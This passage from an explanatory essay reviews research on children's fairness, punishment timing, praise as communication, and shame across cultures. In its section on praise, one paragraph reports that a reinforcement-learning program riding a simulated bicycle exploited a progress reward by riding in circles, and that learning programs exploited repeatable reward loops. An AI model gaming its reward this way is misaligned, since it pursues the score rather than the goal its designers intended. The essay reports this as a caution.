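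Thirty-seven per cent of the six- to eight-year-olds chose to flip the coin, compared with 53 per cent of the nine- to eleven-year-olds. A fair coin should have given the highlighter to about half of those who flipped, but 61 per cent of the younger flippers and 63 per cent of the older ones reported winning it. Counting the children who didn't flip as well, about 79 per cent of the younger group and 75 per cent of the older group ended up with the highlighter. Shaw and colleagues conclude that children become more concerned with looking fair as they grow up, without becoming more willing to lose out by being fair.

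Most of the children who lost seem to have been honest, however. If no winner reported a loss, about a quarter of the losers must have lied to bring the overall winning rate to 62 per cent. The other three-quarters gave up the highlighter although nobody could have checked. Older children were more likely to flip the coin, but those who flipped weren't much more likely to lie. If the additional older flippers had all wanted only to look fair, and so had always claimed to win, while the rest behaved like the younger flippers, about 73 per cent of older flippers would have reported winning. Only 63 per cent did. So some of the older children probably chose the coin because they thought it was fair, and some may have changed their minds when they lost, a possibility that Shaw and colleagues also raise.

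Other studies support the idea that children see a coin toss as fair. In *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game*, one player proposed how to divide something with another, and could propose tossing a coin. At least 94 per cent of the children who received the proposals considered the coin fair, compared with about 60 per cent of adults in an earlier study. Castelli et al., reporting on the same experiment with eight- to ten-year-olds, found that proposers favoured themselves only when the other player clearly had less information, which resembles the eraser results. But children don't always accept the result of a coin toss. In the Social Development and Learning Lab's *Children Consider Procedures, Outcomes, and Emotions when Judging the Fairness of Inequality*, half of seven- and eight-year-olds objected when a fair coin toss gave one child more stickers than another.

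Francesca Gino, a co-author of the veil-of-fairness paper, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On the website Many Co-Authors, her four co-authors on this paper report that she collected none of its data. Alex Shaw adds that he ran the eraser experiments before the two research teams combined their work, and that Natalia Montinari oversaw the coin experiment and analysed the results. Gino helped design the coin experiment and edit the paper.

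### Adults in front of a mirror

Shaw and colleagues adapted the coin task from studies of what the psychologist Daniel Batson called moral hypocrisy: wanting to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. In those studies, adults had to assign a good task and a bad one to themselves and another participant. In a 2002 study, half decided without a coin and half flipped one in private. Most of those who flipped gave themselves the good task, far more than the half expected if everyone had followed the coin.

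In an earlier experiment, from 1999, Batson and his colleagues sat some participants in front of a mirror. Those who flipped the coin there gave themselves the better task about half the time, as expected from a fair coin. The numbers were small, but the result is hard to explain if people care only about what the experimenter thinks, because the mirror didn't help her see the coin. Batson thought people also want to appear moral to themselves, and can do so as long as they don't compare their behavior too closely with their own standards. The mirror made that comparison harder to avoid. But it also showed participants roughly what another person would have seen, so it may have made them feel watched.

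### What would count as a child's own standard?

The simplest evidence of an internalised standard would be fairness that no one else can detect, and many children in the experiments showed it. Nine of the 20 children with erasers in envelopes refused another one, and the five-year-olds who were alone left the spare star where it was in about three-quarters of trials. But some may not have wanted a third eraser or a fifth sticker enough to be tempted. Others may have suspected that the researchers could check, and Engelmann and colleagues did film the children.

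Honesty is better evidence when the child gives up something she wants by telling the truth, as the children who admitted losing the coin flip did. But even young children lie to protect their reputations. In an experiment described in *Being honest won't pay* (2025), children of around five kept most of their stickers and then told another child that they had given away more than they had. The 2025 study itself tested when children expect other people to lie this way, and found that seven-year-olds were beginning to, while five-year-olds were not. Children can apparently tell such lies before they expect them from others.

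Even an honest report might be an attempt to look honest. An experimenter could test this by secretly rigging a coin so that a child won five times in a row. A child who cared mainly about seeming honest might report a loss or two to make her results more believable. A child with a standard of honesty should report all five wins, even if she worried that nobody would believe her.

There is less evidence that children feel guilty when they are alone. Riddell and colleagues mention a study in which three- to seven-year-olds expressed pride and shame only in company. In another, four- to ten-year-olds' posture became more negative after they accidentally put another child at a disadvantage, but only when other people were there. The children may have felt nothing when they were alone, or they may have felt bad and had no reason to show it. A measure that doesn't rely on visible expressions would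 help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could repeat the test that measured three-year-olds' pupils after an accident, but with nobody else in the room and a victim who would never learn who was responsible.

### An audience that isn't there

A child who acts fairly, tells the truth and feels guilty in private might still be responding to an imagined audience. Children adjust their behaviour even for onlookers who have no opinion of them. *Early Reputation Management* reports that three-year-olds were more generous after seeing pictures of eyes. In a study that Engelmann and colleagues cite, six-year-olds behaved better when they believed an invisible person was in the room. Asaba, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Children selectively demonstrate their competence to a puppet* that when a puppet had "seen" four-year-olds fail, the children wanted to show it their later success,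 but only if other people had treated the puppet as if it had a mind.

Shaw and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation for this sensitivity. Our ancestors could seldom be sure that their actions would stay secret, so it may have been safer always to be a little fair. Really caring about fairness might also have been the best way to convince others that they were fair. If so, concern for reputation could explain why people evolved to value fairness, but a child who refuses an eraser today may still do so because she values fairness, without thinking of her reputation.

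The imagined audience is central to Smith's account of conscience. He thought a man would be ashamed of his wrongdoing even if he were certain nobody would ever discover it, because he would see it as an impartial spectator would and imagine the contempt of people who knew the truth. Unlike Shaw's experimenter, this spectator knows all the facts and would know about any hidden eraser.

In all of these experiments, a child who imagines a spectator with full knowledge and fixed values will behave the same way as a child with an internalised standard. The coin task might distinguish the two if a teacher the children admire first convinced them that she didn't mind what they wrote down. If they still admitted their losses, they could not be doing it for her approval, though they might be doing it for a parent's.

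## Can punishment and praise produce a conscience?

A child who is alone in a room and doesn't touch an attractive toy may have a standard of her own, or may be imagining that someone is watching. She may also feel anxious when she reaches for the toy because an adult once told her off for doing that. She could feel this anxiety without having a standard or any idea of what other people think.

Kochanska and Aksan's *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* describes conscience as an inner guiding system with two main parts: moral emotion, such as guilt or discomfort after doing wrong, and behaviour that fits the rules. To produce a conscience in this sense, punishment would have to make a child behave well when nobody is there, and feel bad if she doesn't. Two experiments from the 1960s suggest that it can do at least some of this.

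### Toys for older boys

Justin Aronfreed and Arthur Reber published the first in 1965, as *Internalized behavioral suppression and the timing of social punishment*. An experimenter repeatedly showed boys of about nine or ten a pair of toys, one attractive and one dull, and asked them to pick one up and talk about it. Whenever a boy went for the attractive toy, the experimenter said "No" and told him it was for older boys. Some boys heard this as they reached out, before touching the toy, and others heard it a few seconds later, after picking it up.

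Both groups soon learned to choose the dull toy. The experimenter then made an excuse and left each boy alone with another pair of toys. Most of those who had heard "No" while reaching left the attractive toy where it was, while most of those who had heard it later picked the toy up. All the boys had received the same mild rebuke and behaved equally well in front of the adult, so the few seconds' difference in timing seems to have affected how they behaved alone.

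### Puppies and horsemeat

Richard Solomon, Lucille Turner and Michael Lessac tried longer delays with dogs in *Some effects of delay of punishment on resistance to temptation in dogs* (1968). They offered hungry puppies dry laboratory food and horsemeat, which the puppies preferred. A puppy that touched the meat got a swat on the nose with a rolled-up newspaper, either at once, after 5 seconds or after 15 seconds, by which time it had eaten some of the meat. It could eat the dry food without being punished. With the experimenter in the room, puppies in all three groups learned to leave the meat alone.

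The researchers then left each hungry puppy alone in the room with plenty of meat and very little dry food. Puppies that had been swatted immediately avoided the meat for about two weeks on average, and those swatted after 5 seconds avoided it for about eight days. Those swatted after 15 seconds were eating it within minutes.

Solomon (1964) had already described preliminary observations of this kind in a lecture, *Punishment*. He reported that puppies that had learned to eat pellets instead of horsemeat would starve to death if horsemeat was all they had. He gave no figures, and the later experiment is much better evidence because it compared delays.

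Puppies swatted at once were nervous as they approached the meat, but calmer when they finally ate it. Those swatted late ate readily and seemed frightened afterwards. Early punishment therefore produced something like restraint, while late punishment produced something like guilt. If human consciences worked the same way, we would expect the people who feel most guilty about their misdeeds to be bad at avoiding them.

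### How fear can work in an empty room

Solomon explained restraint with two learning processes, using the example of a rat that gets a shock when it presses a lever for food. First, the rat comes to fear what it sensed just before the shock, including the sight and feel of the lever and the movement of its own paw. Second, the rat becomes more likely to repeat anything that ends the fear, such as retreating to a corner.

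The first process explains why nobody has to be present for a child to hold back. In ordinary avoidance training, an animal learns to fear an outside signal, such as a buzzer, and is safe when the buzzer is silent. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer pointed out that punishment attaches some of the fear to the animal's own movements. Even when the experimenter is gone, a boy feels his arm move as he reaches for a toy. If reaching makes him anxious, pulling his hand back relieves the anxiety, and the relief rewards him for pulling back.

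The delay matters because fear attaches most strongly to what happened just before the punishment. A puppy swatted after 15 seconds has already been eating for a while, so it learns to be afraid while eating, when it is too late to resist. Invented numbers show how this could produce the results. Suppose an immediate swat makes touching the meat cause a fear of 1, and every 5 seconds of delay halves this. Suppose also that the fear halves with every eight days without a swat, and that a hungry puppy eats once its fear is 0.25 or less.

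| Delay before the swat | Fear on touching the meat | Days until the puppy eats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 8 |
| 15 seconds | 0.125 | 0 |

This is close to what the puppies did. The fit shows how a few seconds during training could make a difference of days later, but it isn't evidence for the theory, because there were three adjustable numbers and only three results to match.

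Fear that fades is a poor basis for a conscience, but Solomon thought the effect of punishment lasts much longer when the learner has another way to get what it wants. In a 1943 experiment, John Whiting and Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it. Once the rats had stopped, the researchers gave them a new route to food, and the rats never went back to the old one. The puppies also had an alternative, their dry food, and the boys had a dull toy that they could pick up without a rebuke. In many of the experiments where the effect of punishment soon wore off, the animals had no alternative, so they had to risk punishment or go hungry.

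The experiment with dogs supports this theory better than the one with boys. A nine-year-old understands "that's for older boys", and may draw conclusions from when he hears it. An adult who stops him before he touches a toy seems to be forbidding him to touch it. One who watches him pick it up and then objects might mean that he shouldn't keep it, or might not care very much. The late group may have touched the toy when they were alone because their instruction was less clear. Puppies presumably don't interpret a swat this way, and timing mattered to them too. Conditioned fear therefore probably explains some of the boys' restraint, though the experiment can't show how much.

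### Shame without a history of punishment

People can be ashamed of things nobody has ever punished them for. Suppose a man discovers at the end of a dinner that he has been calling his hostess by her sister's name. He has never done this before, and she was too polite to correct him, but he may still blush about it years later.

A defender of conditioning could reply that fear spreads from punished acts to similar ones. Solomon describes experiments by Neal Miller and his colleagues in which rats stopped running down an alley after being shocked, but ran again in a similar alley. Their fear of the old alley transferred less readily than their habit of running to food. Solomon thought these experiments underestimated how readily fear transfers, because the rats had practised a long run towards food but no equally long run away from the shock. He suspected fear would have spread as widely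 as the habit if they had practised both.

Even if he was right, someone would still have to explain what makes two acts similar. Using the wrong name doesn't look or feel anything like knocking over a glass or arriving late, but all three might make other people think the man careless or rude. The man's fear could spread from one act to another through that similarity only if he already had some idea of what people think of him.

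A similar problem arises when shame depends on a single fact about a stranger. Conditioning can easily explain why a boy swears in front of his friends and not his grandmother, just as a house-trained dog urinates outdoors and not indoors. But suppose a student tells a joke about incompetent dentists, everybody laughs, and then a friend whispers that the woman beside him is a dentist. She looks the same as before, and no dentist has ever told him off for a joke. He is embarrassed because he now expects her to think less of him. Past punishments may have taught him to dread people's low opinion, but they can't explain how he worked out that she might think less of him.

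Giving children reasons also has effects that a simple theory of conditioning doesn't predict. In 1969 Ross Parke published an experiment in which boys heard an unpleasant noise when they chose certain toys. When the experimenter gave little explanation, early punishment worked better than late punishment, as in the earlier studies. When he explained why they shouldn't handle the toys, the boys resisted temptation better and the timing mattered much less. Conditioning theorists could say that the explanation reminded the boys of reaching for the toy, so that the fear attached to reaching despite the delay. If so, any vivid reminder of the act should work as well as a good argument.

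The theory has more difficulty explaining why the effect of a mild threat can outlast that of a severe one. Jonathan Freedman tested this in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He told boys aged about seven to ten not to play with an expensive robot while he was out of the room. He told some that he would be very angry if they did, and others only that it would be wrong. Nearly all obeyed. Several weeks later, a different adult left the boys free to play with the same toys. At least two-thirds of those who had heard the severe threat played with the robot, compared with about a third of those who had heard the mild one.

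In the animal experiments, stronger punishment suppressed behaviour for longer. Solomon reports that as the shock increased from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, the effect on rats, cats and dogs went from alertness, through temporary suppression, to complete suppression without recovery. The comparison with Freedman's boys isn't exact, because they were threatened but not punished. But he also included boys who heard the same threats while he stayed in the room, and for them the severity made little difference weeks later. This suggests that resisting the robot by themselves mattered. Boys who heard a severe threat had an obvious reason for resisting. Boys who heard a mild one may have concluded that they didn't much want the robot or that playing with it was wrong, and still believed this when the threat no longer applied.

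### Praise that leads in circles

All of these experiments tested whether a child or animal would leave something alone. Young children find it much harder to keep doing a tedious job their mothers have set them, and adults tend to use praise to keep them going. The learning rule from the horse-drawing example treats praise as a reward, which causes problems when a task has several steps.

In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (2019), Mark Ho, Fiery Cushman, Michael Littman and Joseph Austerweil asked adults to teach a virtual dog to walk along a path to a door without straying into a garden. The adults could reward or punish the dog for each step. They tended to reward steps in the right direction, including steps back onto the path after the dog had strayed.

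Suppose the door is four steps away. The teacher gives the dog 1 point for each step towards it and takes away half a point for each step back. A dog that walks straight to the door earns 4 points, and the lesson ends. A dog that keeps stepping forwards and back earns half a point for each round trip. After twenty moves it has 5 points and is back at the start, and it can carry on for as long as the teacher does. If the dog wants as many points as possible, it should never go through the door.

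Engineers have met this problem with machines. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported in 1998 that a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle had ridden in circles, because they rewarded it for heading towards its goal and didn't penalise it for heading away. The next year Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one way of adding rewards for progress never changes which behaviour is best:

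extra reward for a move = γΦ(new position) − Φ(old position)

Φ is a score for each position, such as how close it is to the door, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much the learner values later rewards compared with immediate ones. If γ is 1, the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero, because each step back takes away exactly what the step forward added. A teacher who followed this formula would have to be as displeased by each step back as she was pleased by the step forward.

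The people in the experiments did not teach this way. They often gave rewards that the dog could collect again and again by repeating a loop of actions, and they tended to keep giving them even when the dog was a learning program that exploited these loops. Ho and his colleagues concluded that people use praise and punishment mainly to communicate what they want the learner to do.

### Praise as a message

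A learner who understands praise as a message treats it as evidence. Imagine that the dog doesn't know whether its teacher wants it to take the path or cross the lawn, and considers both equally likely. It expects her to praise a step along the path nine times in ten if she wants the path, and one time in ten if she wants the lawn. After one such step and some praise, the probability that she wants the path is

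(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second piece of praise raises it to about 0.99. The dog has now learned nearly everything it can from the praise, so it has no reason to go back and earn the same praise again. It can also finish the walk if the teacher stops praising it, because her silence doesn't change what she wanted.

Under the learning rule, the father's praise for the borrowed horse drawing taught the girl to keep quiet about whose it was. One answer to this problem is that she may understand his praise as a message, in which case she knows he was admiring a drawing he thought was hers. She then learns that he likes pictures of horses, but not whether he minds being deceived.

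The experiments tested adults as teachers, though, and a virtual dog is an unusual learner. They show how people expect praise to work, but parents might be wrong about how it affects their children. A child might also learn in both ways at once, by understanding what her father means and by enjoying his delight.

A message also works only if the listener cares about it. The dog in the example goes to the door only because it has some reason to do what the teacher wants. A girl can understand that her mother wants her to tidy her room and still not do it. Kochanska and Aksan trace the beginnings of conscience to an eager, willing attitude that some young children have towards their parents' guidance. That attitude would give children a reason to comply, but it also needs explaining, and a history of pleasant experiences with their parents is an obvious candidate.

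### The case for reinforcement

Some theorists think that researchers have dismissed reinforcement too quickly. Influential work on cultural evolution has treated it as individual trial and error, which can be slow and also dangerous, as when someone learns which mushrooms are poisonous by eating them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval remove most of this delay and danger, because a scolding is immediate and does less harm than the mistake it prevents. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the seed, the soil or his technique was to blame, but an experienced neighbour can frown at his technique while he is still planting.

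The argument requires that the person frowning is usually trying to help. A father has little to gain from teaching his son to farm badly. In early human groups that hunted together, everyone could see who took too much meat, and everyone had a reason to object. Approval would also have been valuable in itself, since people who moved camp often and owned little depended heavily on their reputations. People could have passed on useful habits this way with grunts and cries, before they had language to explain them or had evolved any special ability to learn norms.

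The paper claims only that norms could have spread this way. It defines a norm very broadly, as a regularity in behaviour, and leaves open how people come to internalise one. In its example, a farmer's child has to plant corn at set distances across a whole field and soon gets careless, so a disapproving adult has to stay nearby. By the paper's definition, the norm has been passed on if the corn ends up evenly spaced, but a conscience would have to keep the child planting carefully after the adult went home.

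Heyes gives reinforcement a large role but not the only one. Her opponents, such as the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, believe that humans inherit mental machinery specialised for learning, following and enforcing norms.

One of their main arguments is that people follow norms even when they have nothing to gain. Diners leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again. Players in economic experiments give money to anonymous strangers they will meet only once, and pay to punish those who contribute nothing. Even three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from how an adult did it first, with remarks like "No, it does not go like this!"

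But a diner who has tipped waiters face to face a thousand times may tip after one meal in a strange town out of habit. A single anonymous choice doesn't distinguish a desire to follow the rule from a habit that hasn't had time to fade. Experimenters would need to give people many such choices, make sure they believed they were anonymous, and see whether they gradually stopped following the rule.

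Heyes also objects to defining norms as rules in people's heads, since that presupposes how the mind handles them. She starts from three kinds of behaviour: complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them. In her account, some of this behaviour depends on automatic learning processes that humans inherit genetically, share with many other animals and use for all sorts of purposes. The rest depends on deliberate thinking about norms, which children build from reasoning and understanding other minds, with help from the people around them. She calls this a cognitive gadget, a specialised ability that people pass on by bringing up children, without specific genes for it.

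The automatic learning in Heyes's theory could explain why puppies and boys hesitate in an empty room. Explaining the student's embarrassment about his joke also requires the theory's deliberate processes, because he has to combine a new fact about the woman beside him with a view about what dentists find insulting. Heyes presents her theory as a framework for research and doesn't claim to have shown that it is right.

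She proposes testing this by comparing what children can do with how much opportunity they have had to learn it. It would favour inherited machinery if children grasp norms after very little relevant experience, and the gadget if their grasp improves in step with the amount of correction, explanation and argument they get from other people. The age of the three-year-olds who protest at the puppet doesn't settle the question, because adults have already corrected most children many times by then.

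## Judgements of shame in fifteen small societies

An account of how children learn norms must also explain why losing other people's good opinion hurts. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and his colleagues base their explanation on the lives of early hunter-gatherers. Anyone who fell ill or had a run of bad luck needed others to feed them, and the others could refuse. *The true trigger of shame* (Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the Shiwiar, who hunt and grow crops in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In one study, 65 per cent of them had at some time been too ill or injured to look after themselves for a long period, and had survived because family and friends provided for them.

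### Working out what an act would cost

Sznycer and his colleagues believe that shame evolved to protect people from being devalued by others, a view they call the information threat theory. In their account, the prospect of shame deters people from acts when the loss of standing would outweigh the benefit. Shame also makes people hide damaging information about themselves. If the information gets out anyway, shame makes them try to limit the harm, for example by apologising or keeping out of sight, and adjust to their lower standing.

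Ideally, the shame a person feels before an act would match the loss he can expect from being found out. Suppose a fisherman could take fish worth 4 to him from a neighbour's net. If the other villagers found out, they would help him less in future, a loss of 10. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he gains by stealing. With a 60 per cent chance, the expected loss is 6 and he should leave the fish alone. His shame should therefore have a strength of 3 in the first case and 6 in the second. If it were always weak, he would steal too often and lose his neighbours' help, and if it were always 10, he would pass up acts that were worth the risk.

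He has to make this estimate before anyone has reacted, so his shame must depend on what he expects the villagers would think. Shame also gives him no reason to be honest when he is safe from discovery. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology, where the theory's supporters did much of this work, describes research in which offenders were less willing to confess to their victims if the victim would think much worse of them, or if the news was unlikely to have spread already. In Sznycer's example, someone who felt ashamed of an affair but not guilty about it might continue it and hide it.

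### Ratings from two groups of people

If these forecasts are accurate, people should expect to feel most ashamed of whatever others would hold against them most. In *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures* (2016), Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues tested this in the United States, India and Israel. They wrote 29 short descriptions of acts, traits and misfortunes, and used 24 of them in Israel. One group rated from 1 to 7 how negatively they would view someone of their own age and sex in each situation. Another group rated how much shame they would feel in that situation themselves.

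The researchers averaged each group's ratings for each situation and calculated the correlation, r, between the two sets of averages. A correlation of 1 means that the averages, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they show no linear trend. The correlation was .69 in the United States, .79 in India and .67 in Israel. Nobody gave both kinds of rating, so people can't have produced these correlations by making their own answers consistent.

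These are some of the American averages:

| Situation | How negatively others would view it | Shame |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a neighbour's shop | 6.29 | 6.08 |
| Having poor table manners | 4.24 | 4.29 |
| Being unable to support one's children | 3.78 | 6.15 |
| Losing a fight badly in public | 3.66 | 5.56 |
| Being single and promiscuous | 3.44 | 3.25 |
| Not being very smart | 3.15 | 4.78 |

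People expected to feel as ashamed of being unable to support their children as of stealing, although the audience rated stealing far more negatively. They also expected more shame over losing a fight and not being smart than the audience's ratings would suggest, and all three gaps were even larger in Israel. Attributional theorists would expect strong shame in these situations because they involve a lack of ability rather than bad behaviour. A defender of the information threat theory could answer that people may pity a man who can't feed his children, and hesitate to say they view him negatively, but still find him less useful as a friend or husband.

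To check whether people were simply rating how unpleasant each situation would be, the researchers asked other groups to rate how sad or anxious they would feel. In this second study, the audience's ratings in the United States had a correlation of .79 with shame, .37 with anxiety and .23 with sadness. In India, the correlations were .82, .57 and .36. Anxiety was related to the audience's ratings, but only shame still predicted them when the researchers took all three emotions into account.

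### From the Amazon to Mongolia

People in these three countries watch many of the same films and use the same websites, so they could have picked up similar values from each other. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, therefore repeated the test with 899 people in 15 small communities. Participants included Shuar foragers in Ecuador, Amazigh farmers in Morocco, nomadic herders in Mongolia and people in Japanese fishing communities. The researchers described 12 situations in general terms, such as "He is lazy", so that they would make sense everywhere. Many participants couldn't read, and most of the communities used a simple four-point scale.

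Shame correlated with the local audience's ratings at .84 on average, with a range of .69 to .94. Shame in each community also correlated with the ratings in the other communities, at .69 on average. So roughly the same acts that shamed the Shuar would make Moroccan farmers think less of a neighbour. Communities that were close together, or had similar languages or religions, did not agree more than others.

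*The Universality of Shame*, UCSB's account of the study, contrasts an evolved emotion with an invention such as the alphabet, which some societies have and others lack. But people everywhere could also learn the same values separately, just as they learn that fire burns. Theft and laziness bother the neighbours in any village, and children can see how the neighbours react. The researchers consider it unlikely that similar conditions produced similar values in such different places, but their data don't rule it out.

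### What the correlations leave open

The correlation of .84 is between averages, which can agree much more closely than individuals do. Suppose each villager's rating of an act combines a view everyone shares with a personal quirk, and that both vary equally from act to act. The correlation between one villager's shame and another's disapproval would then be .5. With n people in each group, the correlation between the group averages would be n/(n + 1), because averaging reduces the effect of the quirks. The groups in these communities averaged about 30 people, which would give a correlation of .97. Shame could therefore follow public opinion closely across a village even if many villagers misjudged what their neighbours thought.

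With only twelve situations, a correlation of .84 in one village is also compatible with a true value anywhere between about .5 and .95. The high correlations in all 15 communities are more persuasive. *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?* (Cohen, Chun and Sznycer, 2020) replicated the 2016 result with students in Hawaii, using analyses planned in advance. The mix of serious and trivial acts in the earlier studies could have inflated the correlations, but *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* reports that shame also followed the local audience's view in the United States and India when the acts were about equally disgraceful.

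None of these tests shows whether people who feel ashamed are responding to other people's opinions or their own. A villager who imagines stealing might predict what her neighbours would think, or she might remember what she herself thinks of thieves. The researchers randomly assigned people to rate shame or to act as the audience, so the two groups will have had much the same opinion of thieves on average. Either way of deciding how ashamed to feel would therefore produce the same high correlation.

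### Excluded after giving everything

Attributional theorists, including June Tangney, Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins, think that shame comes from people's own opinion of themselves. Tangney and two colleagues wrote in 2007 that "people focus on others' evaluations because they are feeling shame, not vice versa". One reason for this view is that when people described their own experiences, shame was no more likely than guilt to have occurred in front of others.

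Robertson and colleagues separated the two kinds of opinion by studying people who had done nothing wrong. In their first experiment, American adults imagined working as a waiter and putting a $50 note into the shared tip box, then taking out $50 in change. Some imagined being alone, others that two colleagues walked in but were busy looking for a phone, and others that the colleagues stared at them as they took the money. People expected to feel more shame when colleagues might have seen them than when they were alone, and somewhat more again when the colleagues were staring.

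The second experiment used real groups. Fifty-seven female students met in groups of four to six, got to know each other, and then went to separate cubicles to earn tokens worth two cents each. They could keep their tokens or put them in a common fund, which the researchers increased by at least half and divided equally. Each woman then heard, falsely, that all the others had contributed everything. The women had contributed 67 per cent on average.

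Next, each woman chose whom she wanted to keep working with. Half of them, picked at random, then read on the computer that nobody had chosen them, along with comments such as "I don't like being with people who won't help." The rest read that everyone had chosen them. Excluded women reported about three-quarters of a point more shame on a five-point scale, after allowing for their contributions. How much they had contributed made no detectable difference to their shame.

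The 25 women who gave all their tokens are the most interesting cases, because they could not have been more generous. The 13 who were excluded reported more shame than the 12 who were not. Relative to the spread of answers, this difference was about as large as in the whole group, but with so few women it could quite easily be due to chance.

An attributional theorist could reply that even these women may have judged themselves badly. A woman who knows she gave everything, and hears that nobody wants her, might conclude that people don't like her. That judgement is about her whole self, and would hurt more because the others had just met her. The researchers measured whether the women felt that others had failed to see their worth, but not whether the women had come to doubt it themselves. In the other experiment, people may have felt foolish for handling shared money in a way that looked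 suspicious.

The experiments still make it hard to claim that other people's opinions play no part in triggering shame, but they don't show that shame can occur without any self-judgement. It would also help to study people who fail by their own standards but not by anyone else's. Suppose a vegetarian secretly eats a steak, and her friends all eat meat and would think no worse of her. Attributional theorists would expect her to be ashamed, but according to the information threat theory she has little reason to be.

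Landers, Sznycer and Durkee (2024) note in *Are self-conscious emotions about the self?* that the same evidence has been cited in support of both theories. They asked 853 people online in the United States and India questions on which the theories made different predictions, and the results in both countries favoured the evolutionary theory. Sznycer is an author of every study of his theory described so far, so tests by people who favour the attributional theory would be especially useful.

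The theories may also be less opposed than they seem. Sznycer suggests that ashamed people may think less of themselves because doing so helps them deal with others, for example by making them expect less and behave more humbly. Believing that you are a failure could then be part of how shame works, even if devaluation by others triggers it.

### Looking at the floor

People who feel shame bow their heads, slump their shoulders and avert their eyes, much as many animals lower themselves when they give up a fight. In 1997 Dacher Keltner and Brenda Buswell argued that embarrassment appeases the people who see it. The psychologist Paul Gilbert connects shame with low rank and submission to stronger rivals. The anthropologist Daniel Fessler thinks that humans inherited a similar response to being subordinate, and later evolved a second form of shame, which people feel when they violate a norm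 and which encourages them to conform.

Sznycer objects that people can be ashamed of being ugly, which violates no norm, and that hiding and lying do nothing to promote conformity. The second point isn't decisive, because a man who dreads exposure may lie about one theft and be careful not to commit another. Robertson and colleagues accept that their experiments can't settle the dispute between the evolutionary theories.

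Onlookers often treat people more kindly when they look ashamed. Landers and Sznycer (2022) review the experiments in *The evolution of shame and its display*. In one, by Keltner and his colleagues, people who were told that a student had failed a presentation were more sympathetic if the student looked ashamed rather than embarrassed. In another, people gave a convicted criminal less prison time if he looked ashamed or embarrassed than if his face was neutral. However, a neutral face may have made him seem callous, so people may have been punishing him for that rather than rewarding him for shame.

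Blushing might work especially well as an apology because people can't do it on purpose. A person who bows her head could be pretending, but if she also turns red, she probably cares what onlookers think. This would explain why people didn't evolve as much control over blushing as over smiling. But a blush is hard to see on dark skin or in poor light, so signalling may not be its original function.

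All these onlookers knew that somebody had done wrong. When onlookers don't know, looking ashamed can give the culprit away. It can also encourage a rival. *“Put your Hands up in the Air”?*, a series of experiments on sport, advises athletes not to show shame because both opponents and teammates react to it. Landers and Sznycer suggest that the posture may sometimes serve as camouflage, since people are slower to find a face, and remember it less well, when its eyes are turned away. They admit that nobody has tested this directly, and it seems less likely to work in a village, where everybody can recognise the culprit by height and clothes.

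How ashamed people act also depends on what others know. In one experiment that Sznycer describes, participants who had been made to feel ashamed received an unfairly small share of some money. They were less angry than other people if the person dividing it knew why they were ashamed, but angrier if that person did not. In another experiment, two players could each cooperate or take advantage of the other. Shame made selfish people cooperate more when they moved second, when taking advantage would plainly be selfish. It had no such effect when both players moved at once and a selfish player could claim to have been afraid of being cheated.

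### Judo players who have never seen a slump

People born blind cannot copy a look of shame from others by sight, so studying them helps test whether the display is learned that way. Tracy and David Matsumoto used photographs of judo players from 36 countries, taken just after their matches at the 2004 Olympics, and then studied blind players at the Paralympics. Tracy and Witkower (2026), in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, report that winners were more likely than losers to raise their heads and spread their arms, even among players blind from birth. According to Landers and Sznycer, the same research found that adults born blind also show the shame display after failing.

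These players can't have copied a posture they had never seen. A coach could have told them to stand up straight, but there is less reason for anyone to have taught them to slump. Defeat is also tiring and disappointing, so a slump after losing a judo match may not show shame in particular. The study is better evidence that the posture is innate than that the players felt the shame a person feels when a friend discovers their lie.

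People do learn when to hide these displays. In a study that Tracy and Witkower describe, Chinese and American gold medallists showed similar amounts of pride after beating foreigners at the Olympics. But after beating people from their own country in national competitions, the Chinese athletes showed less pride than the Americans.

### Shame, vergüenza and nanakedu

Comparisons between countries depend on translating the word "shame". Kollareth, Fernandez-Dols and Russell (*Shame as a Culture-Specific Emotion Concept*, 2018) doubt that the usual translations mean the same thing. They gave students in Boston, Madrid and Thiruvananthapuram, in southern India, stories about people who had failed in some harmless way or done something immoral. The students rated from 0 to 7 how strongly the person in each story would feel various emotions.

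| Word | Harmless failure | Immoral act |
|---|---|---|
| shame (American English) | 5.32 | 4.92 |
| vergüenza (Spanish) | 5.52 | 2.46 |
| nanakedu (Malayalam) | 4.12 | 1.19 |

In all three languages, students rated guilt much higher for the immoral acts than for the harmless failures. Only the Americans thought that an immoral person would also feel a lot of shame. Fessler had found a similar difference in 2004, when Californians' accounts of shame overlapped with guilt more than did accounts of *malu*, the nearest word in Bengkulu, Indonesia. Some of what American psychologists have written about shame may therefore be about how Americans use the word.

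The objection is less damaging to the correlations in the 15 communities, where the researchers used local words for shame. If those words had excluded wrongdoing, stealing would have scored high for disapproval and low for shame, and the correlations should have been weak. But the Malayalam ratings don't fit the information threat theory well. Other people usually think worse of someone who has done something immoral, so *nanakedu* should have been stronger, unless the students assumed that nobody would find out. The Indian responses in the 2016 study don't resolve this, because the participants answered in English.

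### Which acts cost standing

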